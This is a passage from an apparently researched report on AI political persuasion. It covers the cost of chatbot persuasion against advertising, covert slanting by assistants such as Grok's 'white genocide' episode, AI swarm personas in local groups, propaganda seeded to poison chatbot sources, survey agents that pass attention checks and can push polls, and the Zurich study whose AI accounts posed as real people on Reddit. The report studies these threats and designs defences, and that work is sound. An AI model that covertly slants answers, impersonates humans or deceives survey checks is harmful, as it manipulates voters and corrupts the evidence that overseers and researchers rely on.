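| 60% | $1.70 | $80 | $88 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 | $53 | $74 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the top row and the chatbots' costs from the bottom row. If both keep 14% of their survey effect, the experts' median, an advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter and a chatbot about $340 to $530. For a chatbot to be cheaper, the share of its survey effect that it keeps has to be at least 48 times the advertisement's share. Even if chatbots kept their whole survey effect, they would be cheaper only if advertisements kept less than about 2% of theirs.

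A ratio of 1% looks too low for this policy. It implies an effect of 0.05 points, less than half of the 0.13 points that Kalla and Broockman found for contact late in general elections, where most people vote by party. A tuition policy is more like a ballot measure, for which they found an average effect of 3.23 points.

Other choices in the calculation make advertisements look either too expensive or too cheap. The experts guessed the effect one day after viewing, but Chen and colleagues applied the ratio to an effect that had already faded for five weeks, which makes advertisements look slightly too expensive. On the other hand, the 5 points came from a three-minute video, much longer than the advertisements campaigns usually buy. Google's prices for YouTube, $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, were far lower than the practitioners' estimate.

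The assumptions also affect estimates of scale. Chen and colleagues estimated that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000. If the ratio were 14% for both, the advertising campaign would persuade about 294,000 people and the chatbot about 8,000.

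### How much of a chatbot's effect survives outside a survey

The ratio of real-world to experimental effect may be higher for chatbots than for advertisements. Experts expect a video to lose most of its effect partly because viewers look away while it plays. Someone who writes back to a chatbot is attentive, and the $2 to $4 a campaign spends on each conversation already includes the cost of getting that attention. Applying the same 14% to chatbots would therefore partly count inattention twice. For people recruited on Prolific, where the real campaign would look just like the experiment, a ratio near 100% is plausible for opinions. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached them all would persuade about 5,500.

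Paid volunteers also seem easier to persuade than other people. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and concluded that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta. Velez and colleagues found a similar gap. In their preliminary trial on Prolific, one conversation arguing against a person's view of basic income shifted that view by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. In their main experiment, one openly persuasive conversation shifted registered voters' views by 0.36 standard deviations. Those voters had already answered questions about basic income for weeks, which may have made their opinions firmer.

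The same experiment provides the only direct estimate of a chatbot's lab-to-field ratio in ordinary use. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had about 9% of the effect of the open conversation (0.034 ÷ 0.36), counting people who never received an argument. Among those who did, the ratio was about 19% (95% interval: 0 to 38%). These ratios are for brief hidden mentions, so a conversation that someone chooses to have about politics would probably keep more of its effect outside the lab.

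Stronger models do not change the comparison much. Chen, Kalla and Le found in August 2025 that newer chatbots raised support for the tuition policy 1.5 times as much as a campaign video did. If that advantage lasted, the cheapest chatbot would cost $32 per persuaded voter at a ratio of 100%, still more than four times the $7 for an advertisement at 14%. The chatbots' average effect was 20.3 points, no higher than Claude's in March. They outperformed the video because its effect was smaller this time, 13.5 points instead of 19.1. Differences between the samples may explain that drop, so the result is weak evidence that models became more persuasive in those five months.

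At a ratio of 100% and with the older models' effect, a conversation would have to cost less than about 36 cents to match the $7 advertisement. The model accounts for only about 5 cents of a conversation's cost. Nearly all the rest is spent finding someone willing to talk, and three channels could avoid that expense.

### Assistants that people already use

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to reach its users. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was too blatant to go unnoticed. Velez and colleagues tested a subtler attempt to sway users, which barely changed their opinions and still made some of them suspicious.

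A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably lose users. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from conversations in which the chatbot had subtly brought up basic income, and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. A model that predicts which answers people prefer scored the subtle replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. No user saw the openly persuasive replies, so this result is only a prediction of users' preferences.

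The results are less reassuring about questions that users choose to ask an AI. Someone who asks about candidates for a county council or a judgeship may have heard nothing else about them, and often has no party label to go by. A slanted answer would reach that person without anyone having to arrange the conversation, and would compete with little other information. No published field experiment appears to have tested this.

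Companies can also train their models to be even-handed. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it aims for comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers. Outside researchers can check a chatbot for slant by asking it the same questions repeatedly, which they could not do with a campaign that spoke to voters in private.

### AI swarms

Campaigns could also send AI accounts into conversations that people are already having. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. Schroeder and Badji (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, define a malicious swarm as a coordinated, persistent and adaptive system of many agents designed for influence operations. The definition excludes networks of fake personas that a central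 operator manages, and operators who only use AI to write posts.

Suppose a town is about to decide on a wind farm, and a dozen residents write most of the posts in its Facebook group. An operator adds 15 AI personas, which spend three months chatting about lost dogs and roadworks. Then, one after another, they start posting concerns about turbine noise. Residents would see what looked like a majority of their neighbours forming against the wind farm, and the personas would patiently answer each doubt that residents raised.

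By Chen and colleagues' arithmetic, a persuaded voter would cost only about $7 if a persona could hold a persuasive conversation for the 5 cents that the model costs, assuming the same 14% ratio as with an advertisement. The real cost would be higher, since operators also have to create accounts, keep them from being detected and find people who will reply to strangers.

One-to-one experiments are a poor guide to such a campaign, because its danger would come from many people appearing to agree. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot posing as a teacher from El Paso was no more persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI, so disguise alone seems to add little. But their experiment did not test the effect of apparent agreement.

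Schroeder and Badji find no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect the necessary parts, such as agents that coordinate with each other, to keep getting better and more accessible. Their paper covers Africa, where the shortage of training data in many languages could affect what attackers can do and how well defenders can respond. Most persuasion experiments took place in Britain and the United States, so there is even less evidence to support forecasts for African countries.

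### Propaganda written for chatbots

An operator who controls neither a chatbot nor its users can still try to change the text it draws on, because chatbots learn from web text and many also search the web before answering. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, a Moscow-based network called Pravda runs about 150 websites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls this tactic "LLM grooming". The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so human readers are unlikely to be the main audience.

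Audits have produced different estimates of how well this works. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard on 15 false stories the network had spread and found that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Other researchers later tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok on Kremlin-linked claims and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. Another 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, but most of those answers warned that the sources were unverified or disputed.

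The audits used different chatbots and different claims, which probably explains some of the gap. They also differ on the cause. NewsGuard blamed deliberate infiltration, while the researchers who found 5% blamed data voids, subjects with so little reliable information that poor sources dominate the search results. An article in Lawfare describes how the two can work together. Operators repeat a distinctive claim across many fringe sites, and a chatbot that searches for it finds little else. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, also describes data voids as a possible target for hostile states.

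Both audits chose questions about known falsehoods, so neither percentage estimates how many people those falsehoods reach. If 8% of American adults ask chatbots about an election, and one in 100 of them asks about a subject on which someone has planted a false story, a chatbot that repeats the story 33% of the time would give it to about 70,000 people. At 5%, about 10,000 people would receive it. These totals depend just as much on the one-in-100 figure, which is invented because no audit has measured how often people ask about planted stories.

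### Why the effects may stay small

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that it is easier to persuade people who are already listening than to get their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. This is a good argument about campaigns, which have to compete for attention. It is weaker for assistants, because their users have already decided to listen, although few of them want to talk about politics.

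Competing messages should also keep effects small. In a national election both sides can use chatbots, and voters also hear from friends, journalists and opponents. But competition protects people only if they hear the other side. A well-funded campaign on an obscure ballot measure may face no organised opposition, and a voter who relies on one assistant for everything hears only one summary.

Voters' existing beliefs are perhaps the best reason to expect small effects on votes for well-known candidates. Party loyalty kept most of the campaigns that Kalla and Broockman reviewed from changing votes. The best counterargument is that chatbots have moved committed people in surveys, including likely Trump voters, who shifted about 4 points towards Kamala Harris. But if effects in the field are 14% as large as in the lab, 4 points becomes about half a point, and some of that would fade before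 election day.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuasion worked as well in the world as in surveys, there should be signs of it by now. Every campaign and intelligence agency can already use models that out-persuade expert humans, yet nobody can point to clear results outside experiments.

The lack of evidence is less informative because researchers can't see voters' conversations with campaign bots or detect a half-point effect in ordinary polls, and because campaigns have had the strongest models for only a short time. Tadepalli's argument does count against very large effects, since a ten-point swing in a national election would be hard to miss.

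### Why past research may mislead

Forecasts that rely on past research may be wrong partly because chatbots' influence could grow over time. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form attachments to them. Past campaigns had no equivalent of an assistant that someone consults every day for years. People who trusted Velez and colleagues' chatbot were not clearly more persuaded by it, which is mildly reassuring, but they had used it for only about three months.

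If the mechanisms that Yang and colleagues describe amplify one another, an argument that fails to persuade someone in 2026 might persuade the same person in 2030. No experiment lasting weeks could rule this out. But the case for amplification so far rests mostly on reasoning about how the mechanisms interact, and it has not produced an estimate that could replace the older ones in a forecast.

A determined company could also train its model to persuade or steer it towards biased sources, which might make the effect several times larger than Velez and colleagues found. Someone who expects small effects would reply that even a fivefold increase, from 0.034 to 0.17 standard deviations, would be less than half the effect of one open conversation, and that users would be more likely to notice.

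### Results that would refute the forecast

The table compares two forecasts, one that treats chatbot conversations like earlier campaign contacts and one that is deliberately high. The first bases its reach on the vendor's statement that 0.5–2% of the people his bots text have a long conversation. The second assumes that every adult who told AP-NORC they had used AI to learn about the midterms, or planned to, has a persuasive conversation, and that all these conversations are slanted the same way. It also uses the experts' highest guess for the lab-to-field ratio.

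| Factor | Forecast from past research | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1% | 21% |
| Effect in a survey experiment | 13 points | 20 points |
| Lab-to-field ratio | 14% | 60% |
| Persistence after about a month | 40% | 40% |
| **Lasting change across the country** | **0.007 points** | **1 point** |

In an electorate of 50 million, the first forecast means about 3,600 extra supporters and the second about 500,000, a 1-point change that could decide a close election. The second forecast is about 140 times the first, and the difference in reach alone accounts for a factor of 21.

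These results would show that past research had been a poor guide:

- **Votes for candidates.** Chatbot contact in the last two months of a general election moves votes by 2 points or more in a randomized trial. Past campaigns averaged 0.13 points, with an upper limit of 0.55. A trial would need about 10,000 voters in each group to detect a 2-point effect reliably.
- **Ordinary use.** People who receive a slanted chatbot's arguments during everyday use keep more than half the effect of an open survey conversation. The upper limit in the eight-week trial was 38%.
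- **Accumulation.** The effect grows steadily over months of exposure, instead of levelling off or fading between conversations.
- **Reach.** Company records show that a covert campaign held long political conversations with more than a tenth of a country's voters.
- **Swarms.** Users whose online communities contained coordinated AI accounts change their opinions by more than 0.2 standard deviations compared with similar users elsewhere. For 17 of the 18 policy measures in the study of Russian posts on Twitter, researchers could rule out an effect that large.

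The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but fixing them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. People who expect large effects should also say what would change their minds. Their forecast would look much weaker if several long trials, using models trained to persuade and topics that users raised themselves, still found effects below about 0.05 standard deviations. An election without an obvious scandal would not settle the question, because even a 1-point shift would not be visible in the result.

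## Designing a tracker of resilience

No country appears to run a regular survey that would show whether its people are becoming easier for AI to persuade. Existing persuasion experiments differ too much in their models, issues and control groups to show this either. A tracker would need its own persuasion experiment, along with measures of reach, judgement, trust and polarization.

### A standing persuasion test

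A standing persuasion test is the same controlled persuasion experiment repeated on fresh samples over time. Every quarter, researchers would draw a new random sample of adults. Each person would rate one of 20 fixed issues from 0 to 100 and then talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes. For a randomly chosen part of the sample, the chatbot would argue for or against the policy, with the side also chosen at random. For the control group it would chat about something unrelated, such as cooking. Everyone would then rate the issue again. The result for that wave is:

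reading = average movement towards the assigned side in the persuasion group − the same average in the control group

People in the control group also get an assigned side, although nobody argues it to them, so that the two averages are comparable. If the reading is 9 points one year and 12 the next, the same kind of conversation is moving people a third more. Asking some participants again a month later would measure how much of the effect lasts.

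Each wave needs new participants because people who have already taken the test know what to expect. The issues have to stay the same for the results to be comparable across waves, but they go out of date, for instance when a parliament passes the policy in question. Statistical offices face the same problem with the basket of goods they use to measure inflation, and they replace a few items at a time. A tracker could retire four issues a year and run their replacements alongside them for one wave.

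### Telling changing people from changing models

A rising reading could mean that people have become easier to persuade or that chatbots have become better at persuading. Researchers can separate these explanations by using two chatbots in every wave, one that never changes and one that is up to date. Suppose the readings were:

| Year | Frozen model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 points | 9 points |
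| 2028 | 7 points | 12 points |

The current model's persuasive effect rose by 3 points, while the frozen model's fell by 2. People had therefore become more resistant to an unchanged persuader, and the 5-point difference between the two models in 2028 came from better AI. A tracker that used only the current model would have made the public look less resistant.

Researchers have to keep the frozen model's weights on their own computers, because companies update and retire the models they host. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points in the British experiments. The frozen model's instructions have to stay the same too. The current model should be tested with several sets of instructions, since the facts-and-evidence prompt made some models more persuasive and others less.

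A frozen model will also become outdated. By 2030, a model from 2027 would lack information about three years of events, and its arguments might persuade fewer people for that reason alone. The researchers could therefore freeze a newer model every two years and run it alongside the old one. If both models became less persuasive over time, the public had probably become more resistant. If only the older one did, it had probably become outdated.

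### How many people each wave needs

Suppose a tracker also asks an ordinary yes-or-no question, such as whether elections are counted honestly, and half the public says yes. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For separate samples in each wave, the number of people needed per wave is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the starting share, d is the change to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the standards of 5% significance and 80% power. To detect a 1-point change from 50%, n is 7.85 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01², or about 39,200 people per wave. Detecting a half-point change would take four times as many.

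Interviewing the same people in every wave is much cheaper because fewer are needed. Most people repeat their earlier answer, which removes much of the random difference between two samples. If the correlation between people's answers in two waves is r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r. At a correlation of 0.8, the panel needs about 7,800 people (39,200 × 0.2).

Panels lose members. In the four-week Italian study by Carrillo and colleagues, 2,644 people registered and only 814 (31%) finished all four conversations. Each conversation required ten turns and an opening message of at least 50 words, so a short questionnaire should lose fewer people. If those who leave are mostly people who distrust surveys, trust within the panel will seem to rise. Comparing the panel with a small fresh sample in each wave would show whether it still represented the country.

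The persuasion test needs its own sample-size calculation. Its result in each wave is the difference between two groups' averages, so a change between waves includes the random error in four averages. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, and a correlation of 0.8 between people's ratings before and after the conversation, detecting a 2-point change takes about 2,500 people in each group. A wave with a control group, a frozen model and a current model needs about 7,600 people, which would cost about $18,000 at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific.

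That price is for volunteers from Prolific, who may be easier to persuade than other people. Prolific has roughly 110,000 active American users, so the tracker would run out of them after about 14 waves. Recruiting people by post from lists of addresses costs far more. A realistic compromise is to survey volunteers every quarter and a sample recruited by post once a year, to check whether the two groups' results move in the same direction.

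### Trials that changed people's resistance

A test of resistance is useful only if resistance can change and the test can detect the change. Two 2026 trials suggest that both are true.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. The AI argued against each person's starting view, or for a random side if that view was near the middle. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side.

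The warning cut the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. In the Grok experiment, also telling people which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance.

The reduction of about a half is less certain than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced movement by 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42-point average among people without a warning. The two methods weight the individual results differently, and the 8.42 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The experiments also had no group that talked about something neutral, so they measure the effect of the warning but not how far the AI moved people, which a standing test has to measure.

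The other trial taught people how chatbots work by having them act as one. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players go through three stages of an LLM's training by predicting the next word, imitating model answers and choosing which of two replies people would prefer. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots, which asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel.

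Players had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted than people who watched the video. If half of the video group complied, about 37% of players would have. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true effect could be very small. The trial had about 46 people in each combination of training and chatbot, too few to show whether the game worked better against one chatbot than another.

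Both trials tested people soon after the lesson, so neither shows how long the protection lasts. A standing test could show whether lessons like these made any difference after schools or chatbot companies had given them to millions of people. If the whole public gained as much as Orchinik and Rand's participants did, the reading would fall by about 2 points, which is just large enough for a wave of 7,600 people to detect.

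### Resistance to accurate arguments

In the role-play trial, the players were also less likely to give to Save the Children. The 42% figure combines refusing an honest charity with refusing someone who asks for money without giving a reason. Among the people who paid, players gave more than non-players to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the unexplained request ($43.18 against $60.82). This suggests that the players were selective, but the comparison is between small groups of people who had already agreed to pay.

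Orchinik and Rand also leave their warning's effect on beneficial persuasion to future work. Earlier warnings about AI made people doubt true news as well as false news, and accusing a chatbot of political bias made its corrections less persuasive. A falling reading in the standing test is therefore good news only if people remain open to good arguments.

A tracker cannot settle this with policy questions, so it could add factual questions with known answers and randomly assign the chatbot to argue for the right answer or a wrong one, as Jones, Wong and colleagues did. The table shows two countries where misleading arguments had the same effect at first and half that effect later.

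| Situation | Movement towards the truth after accurate arguments | Movement away from it after misleading ones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 points | 8 points | 2 |
| People become suspicious of all AI | 5 points | 4 points | 1 |
| People become better judges | 10 points | 4 points | 6 |

In the suspicious country, a chatbot that explains a vaccine's safety record has also lost half its effect. A third version of the chatbot could mislead people using only true statements, as the hypothetical chatbot that argued against a nuclear power station did.

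Researchers would have to correct the misleading arguments immediately afterwards and avoid questions on which a mistaken belief could do harm, such as drug doses. However, people may resist persuasion less on a harmless question, such as the length of a bridge, than on something they care about.

### Respondents who are not people

Any part of a tracker that uses online surveys needs human respondents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys by itself. It gives itself an age, income and political party, remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse as a person would, and makes plausible typing mistakes. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It typed 17 every time it was asked to type 17 if human or the first digits of pi if an LLM. Westwood also showed that an operator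 can tell it to push a poll in a chosen direction.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that the agent only completed a survey that a person had handed to it, and did not have to open an account on a survey platform, build up a credible history and avoid detection for months. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but the distinction is fair.

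Better evidence on how many such agents there are came in October 2026 from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to respondents on seven platforms, a range of AI agents, and 211 people they met in person. The in-person group was essential because it showed that some tests were hard for humans. Five tests worked, and the best one looked for text that was typed too fast or too evenly, or pasted in. The others included questions that are easy for an AI and hard for a person, and instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

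Only 2.4% of the people met in person failed any of the five checks. On the platforms, the share was 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were probably people who pasted in text or looked up answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Others may belong to an industry of people abroad who fill in surveys for money under false identities, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

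Fake respondents would distort the standing persuasion test in a misleading direction. Random assignment spreads them evenly across the groups, so they cannot create an effect, but they can dilute one:

measured effect = (1 − f) × effect on people + f × effect on fakes

If a conversation moves people by 10 points, and 20% of respondents are bots that ignore it, the measured effect is 8 points. A growing share of bots would therefore look like growing resilience. If the bots were easier to persuade than people, the measured effect would rise instead.

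The best-performing agent in Zhang and colleagues' study had full knowledge of their tests and went undetected. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, versus 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward. The researchers therefore consider it unprofitable, but a government that wanted to distort a tracker would not need to make money. If 250 of a survey's 5,000 respondents were fakes who all gave the same answer to a question, and the real respondents were evenly split, the result would move by 2.5 points. This would cost about $1,600, if the fakes could get onto the platform. The shift is more than twice the change that the 39,200-person sample is meant to detect.

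The sensible defences are to test about 200 people in person each year, to apply several detection tests at once and to change them between waves, because the best agent got through by knowing the tests. Some signs of an AI respondent are simple. When *Just Be Human* (2026) copied Westwood's answering system, 84 of 200 simulated respondents chose "I don't know" at least once, while no human respondent did.

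### Simulated participants

Deliberately using simulated people to save money could go wrong, as Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows. In the experiment, 8,913 people discussed subjects such as nuclear energy and animal testing with chatbots that argued against their views. The lab then repeated the exercise with o4-mini, an OpenAI model, playing the participant. The table shows how often the human and simulated participants moved at all toward the chatbot's position.

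| Persuading model | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

The lab found a similar trend among real and simulated people and suggested that simulation might work once researchers had corrected for the differences. That looks difficult because the simulated people overstated persuasion by 46 points for GPT-4o and by less than one for o4-mini, so no single correction would fit. Of the nine models tested on both groups, GPT-4o was the second least persuasive with real people but the second most persuasive with simulated ones.

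*Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* reports that simulated answers tend to vary less than people's, and concludes that they can help weed out badly worded questions but cannot replace human samples. A tracker could use simulated answers to find confusing questions before a survey wave begins.

### Consent and the Reddit experiment

People may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, which is a reason to study persuasion in secret. Researchers at the University of Zurich did so between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Its users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

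*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes how LLMs wrote 16 replies to each post, another LLM picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account that looked human posted it. Some replies drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which an LLM had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for replies from ordinary users.

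The sixfold gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped posts that users later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unconvincing reply, the reported success rate would be too high. The 3% human rate also includes hasty comments by passing users, whereas each of the AI's replies was chosen over 15 others. Users also lose nothing by awarding a delta, and they come to the forum to have their minds changed.

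The Reddit forum's rules ban AI-generated comments, and the researchers had not asked its members or moderators for consent. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish their results. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was also concerned about the profiling of users.

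An ethics committee had seen the plan in advance. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that in April 2024 the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the team non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said research without prior consent can be acceptable if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data, and a study inside a community needs permission from whoever looks after it. Hurst thought the Zurich study was probably not low-risk, because it had an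 AI pose as a trauma therapist.

A standing persuasion test would not meet these conditions, because researchers can answer its question with volunteers. It should therefore ask for consent, but asking may itself reduce the persuasion being measured. Telling participants that an AI may try to persuade them resembles the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested, which reduced persuasion considerably. Advance notice made little difference in the conspiracy-theory experiments of Costello, Pennycook and Rand, so the size of the problem is unclear. The tracker should at least use the same consent wording in every wave, so that the effect of a revised form isn't mistaken for a change in resilience.

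### A minimal set of indicators

The table sets out eight indicators that would cover the main parts of resilience. The frequencies and owners are suggestions.

| Indicator | Data source | Frequency | Owner | What movement would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Random samples of posts, weighted by views | Twice a year | Fact-checkers' consortium | A rise: more falsehood in feeds, whoever wrote it | Platforms rarely give random samples, and private messages are missing |
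| Political use of chatbots | One fixed survey question | Quarterly | Statistics office | A rise: a slanted model could reach more people | People misremember what they asked |
| Discernment (d′) and response bias | Test with new headlines | Twice a year | University team | Lower d′: worse judgement. Bias towards "false": more doubt | Results depend on the headlines |
| Trust gap | Trust ratings, and a test with right and wrong chatbot advice | Yearly | University team | A fall: people distinguish less between good and bad sources | Someone has to rate the sources |
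| Factual gap and accuracy | Panel, with some people paid for right answers | Quarterly | Statistics office | A wider gap: camps disagree more about facts | Some answers are cheering for a party |
| Resistance to misleading arguments | Standing persuasion test | Quarterly | Independent institute | Frozen model's effect rises: people are easier to mislead | Paid volunteers pay attention |
| Openness to accurate arguments | Standing persuasion test | Quarterly | Independent institute | Effect falls: people are harder to inform | Works only for questions with known answers |
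| Recovery | Panel questions within days of a false story, then weekly | After each shock | Statistics office | Slower return to accurate belief: weaker response | No two shocks are alike |

Researchers should keep the indicators separate, as the Council of Europe's method does, but compare them with one another. If the current model's persuasive effect grew but the frozen model's did not, and prevalence and discernment held steady, the cause would be changes in the models, and media literacy lessons would be a poor response. If people became less open to accurate arguments as well as less swayed by misleading ones, a government should check whether its own warnings were making them cynical.

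Governments can fund the tracker but should not run the persuasion test. The test produces a list of which arguments persuade which people, and a government could use that list to win an election. An independent institute could run the test, publish the averages for each wave, and keep the individual conversations private. It should also publish its analysis plan before each wave, so that nobody can choose a measure afterwards because it makes the results look good.

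### Studying a real campaign

A panel that is already running would let researchers study a real campaign using data from before it started. Suppose a covert network spreads an invented story that a new national identity card records its holder's location, and the researchers learn about it from a platform's takedown notice. They can sort panel members who had already agreed to share their social media data into those who received the story and those who did not, and ask all of them the same question as in previous waves.

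| Group | Believed it before | Believe it after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the story | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| Did not receive it | 30% | 33% | +3 |

The people who received the story were more suspicious to begin with, so comparing the two groups only afterwards would give a misleading 17 points. Subtracting the second group's change from the first group's gives a better estimate of 7 points (10 − 3). This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that belief would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the campaign. Data from several earlier waves can make that assumption more or less believable. If belief in the first group had already been rising by 5 points a wave, most of the 7 points would probably have happened anyway.

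A panel of 7,800 could detect only fairly large effects in this way. If 5% of its members (390 people) had received the story, and the correlation between waves was 0.8, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 4.6 points or more. Across the whole country, that is a shift of only 0.23 points (0.05 × 4.6). A campaign that reached 1% of people would need an effect of about 10 points on those people to be reliably detected.

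Even a clear result would not prove that the campaign caused the change. Something else may have affected the same people at the same time, such as a favourite politician attacking the card. The story may also have reached the comparison group through friends, which would make the estimate too low. Like the studies of Russian posts on Twitter, the comparison would miss any loss of trust that news of the operation caused in both groups.

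When a platform finds an operation, it could provide firmer evidence by immediately notifying a random half of the people who received the operation's posts and notifying the other half a week later. Comparing the two halves during that week would show whether the notice helped people return to accurate beliefs. It would not show how much harm the campaign had done, because the platform cannot randomize exposure to a campaign that has already happened.
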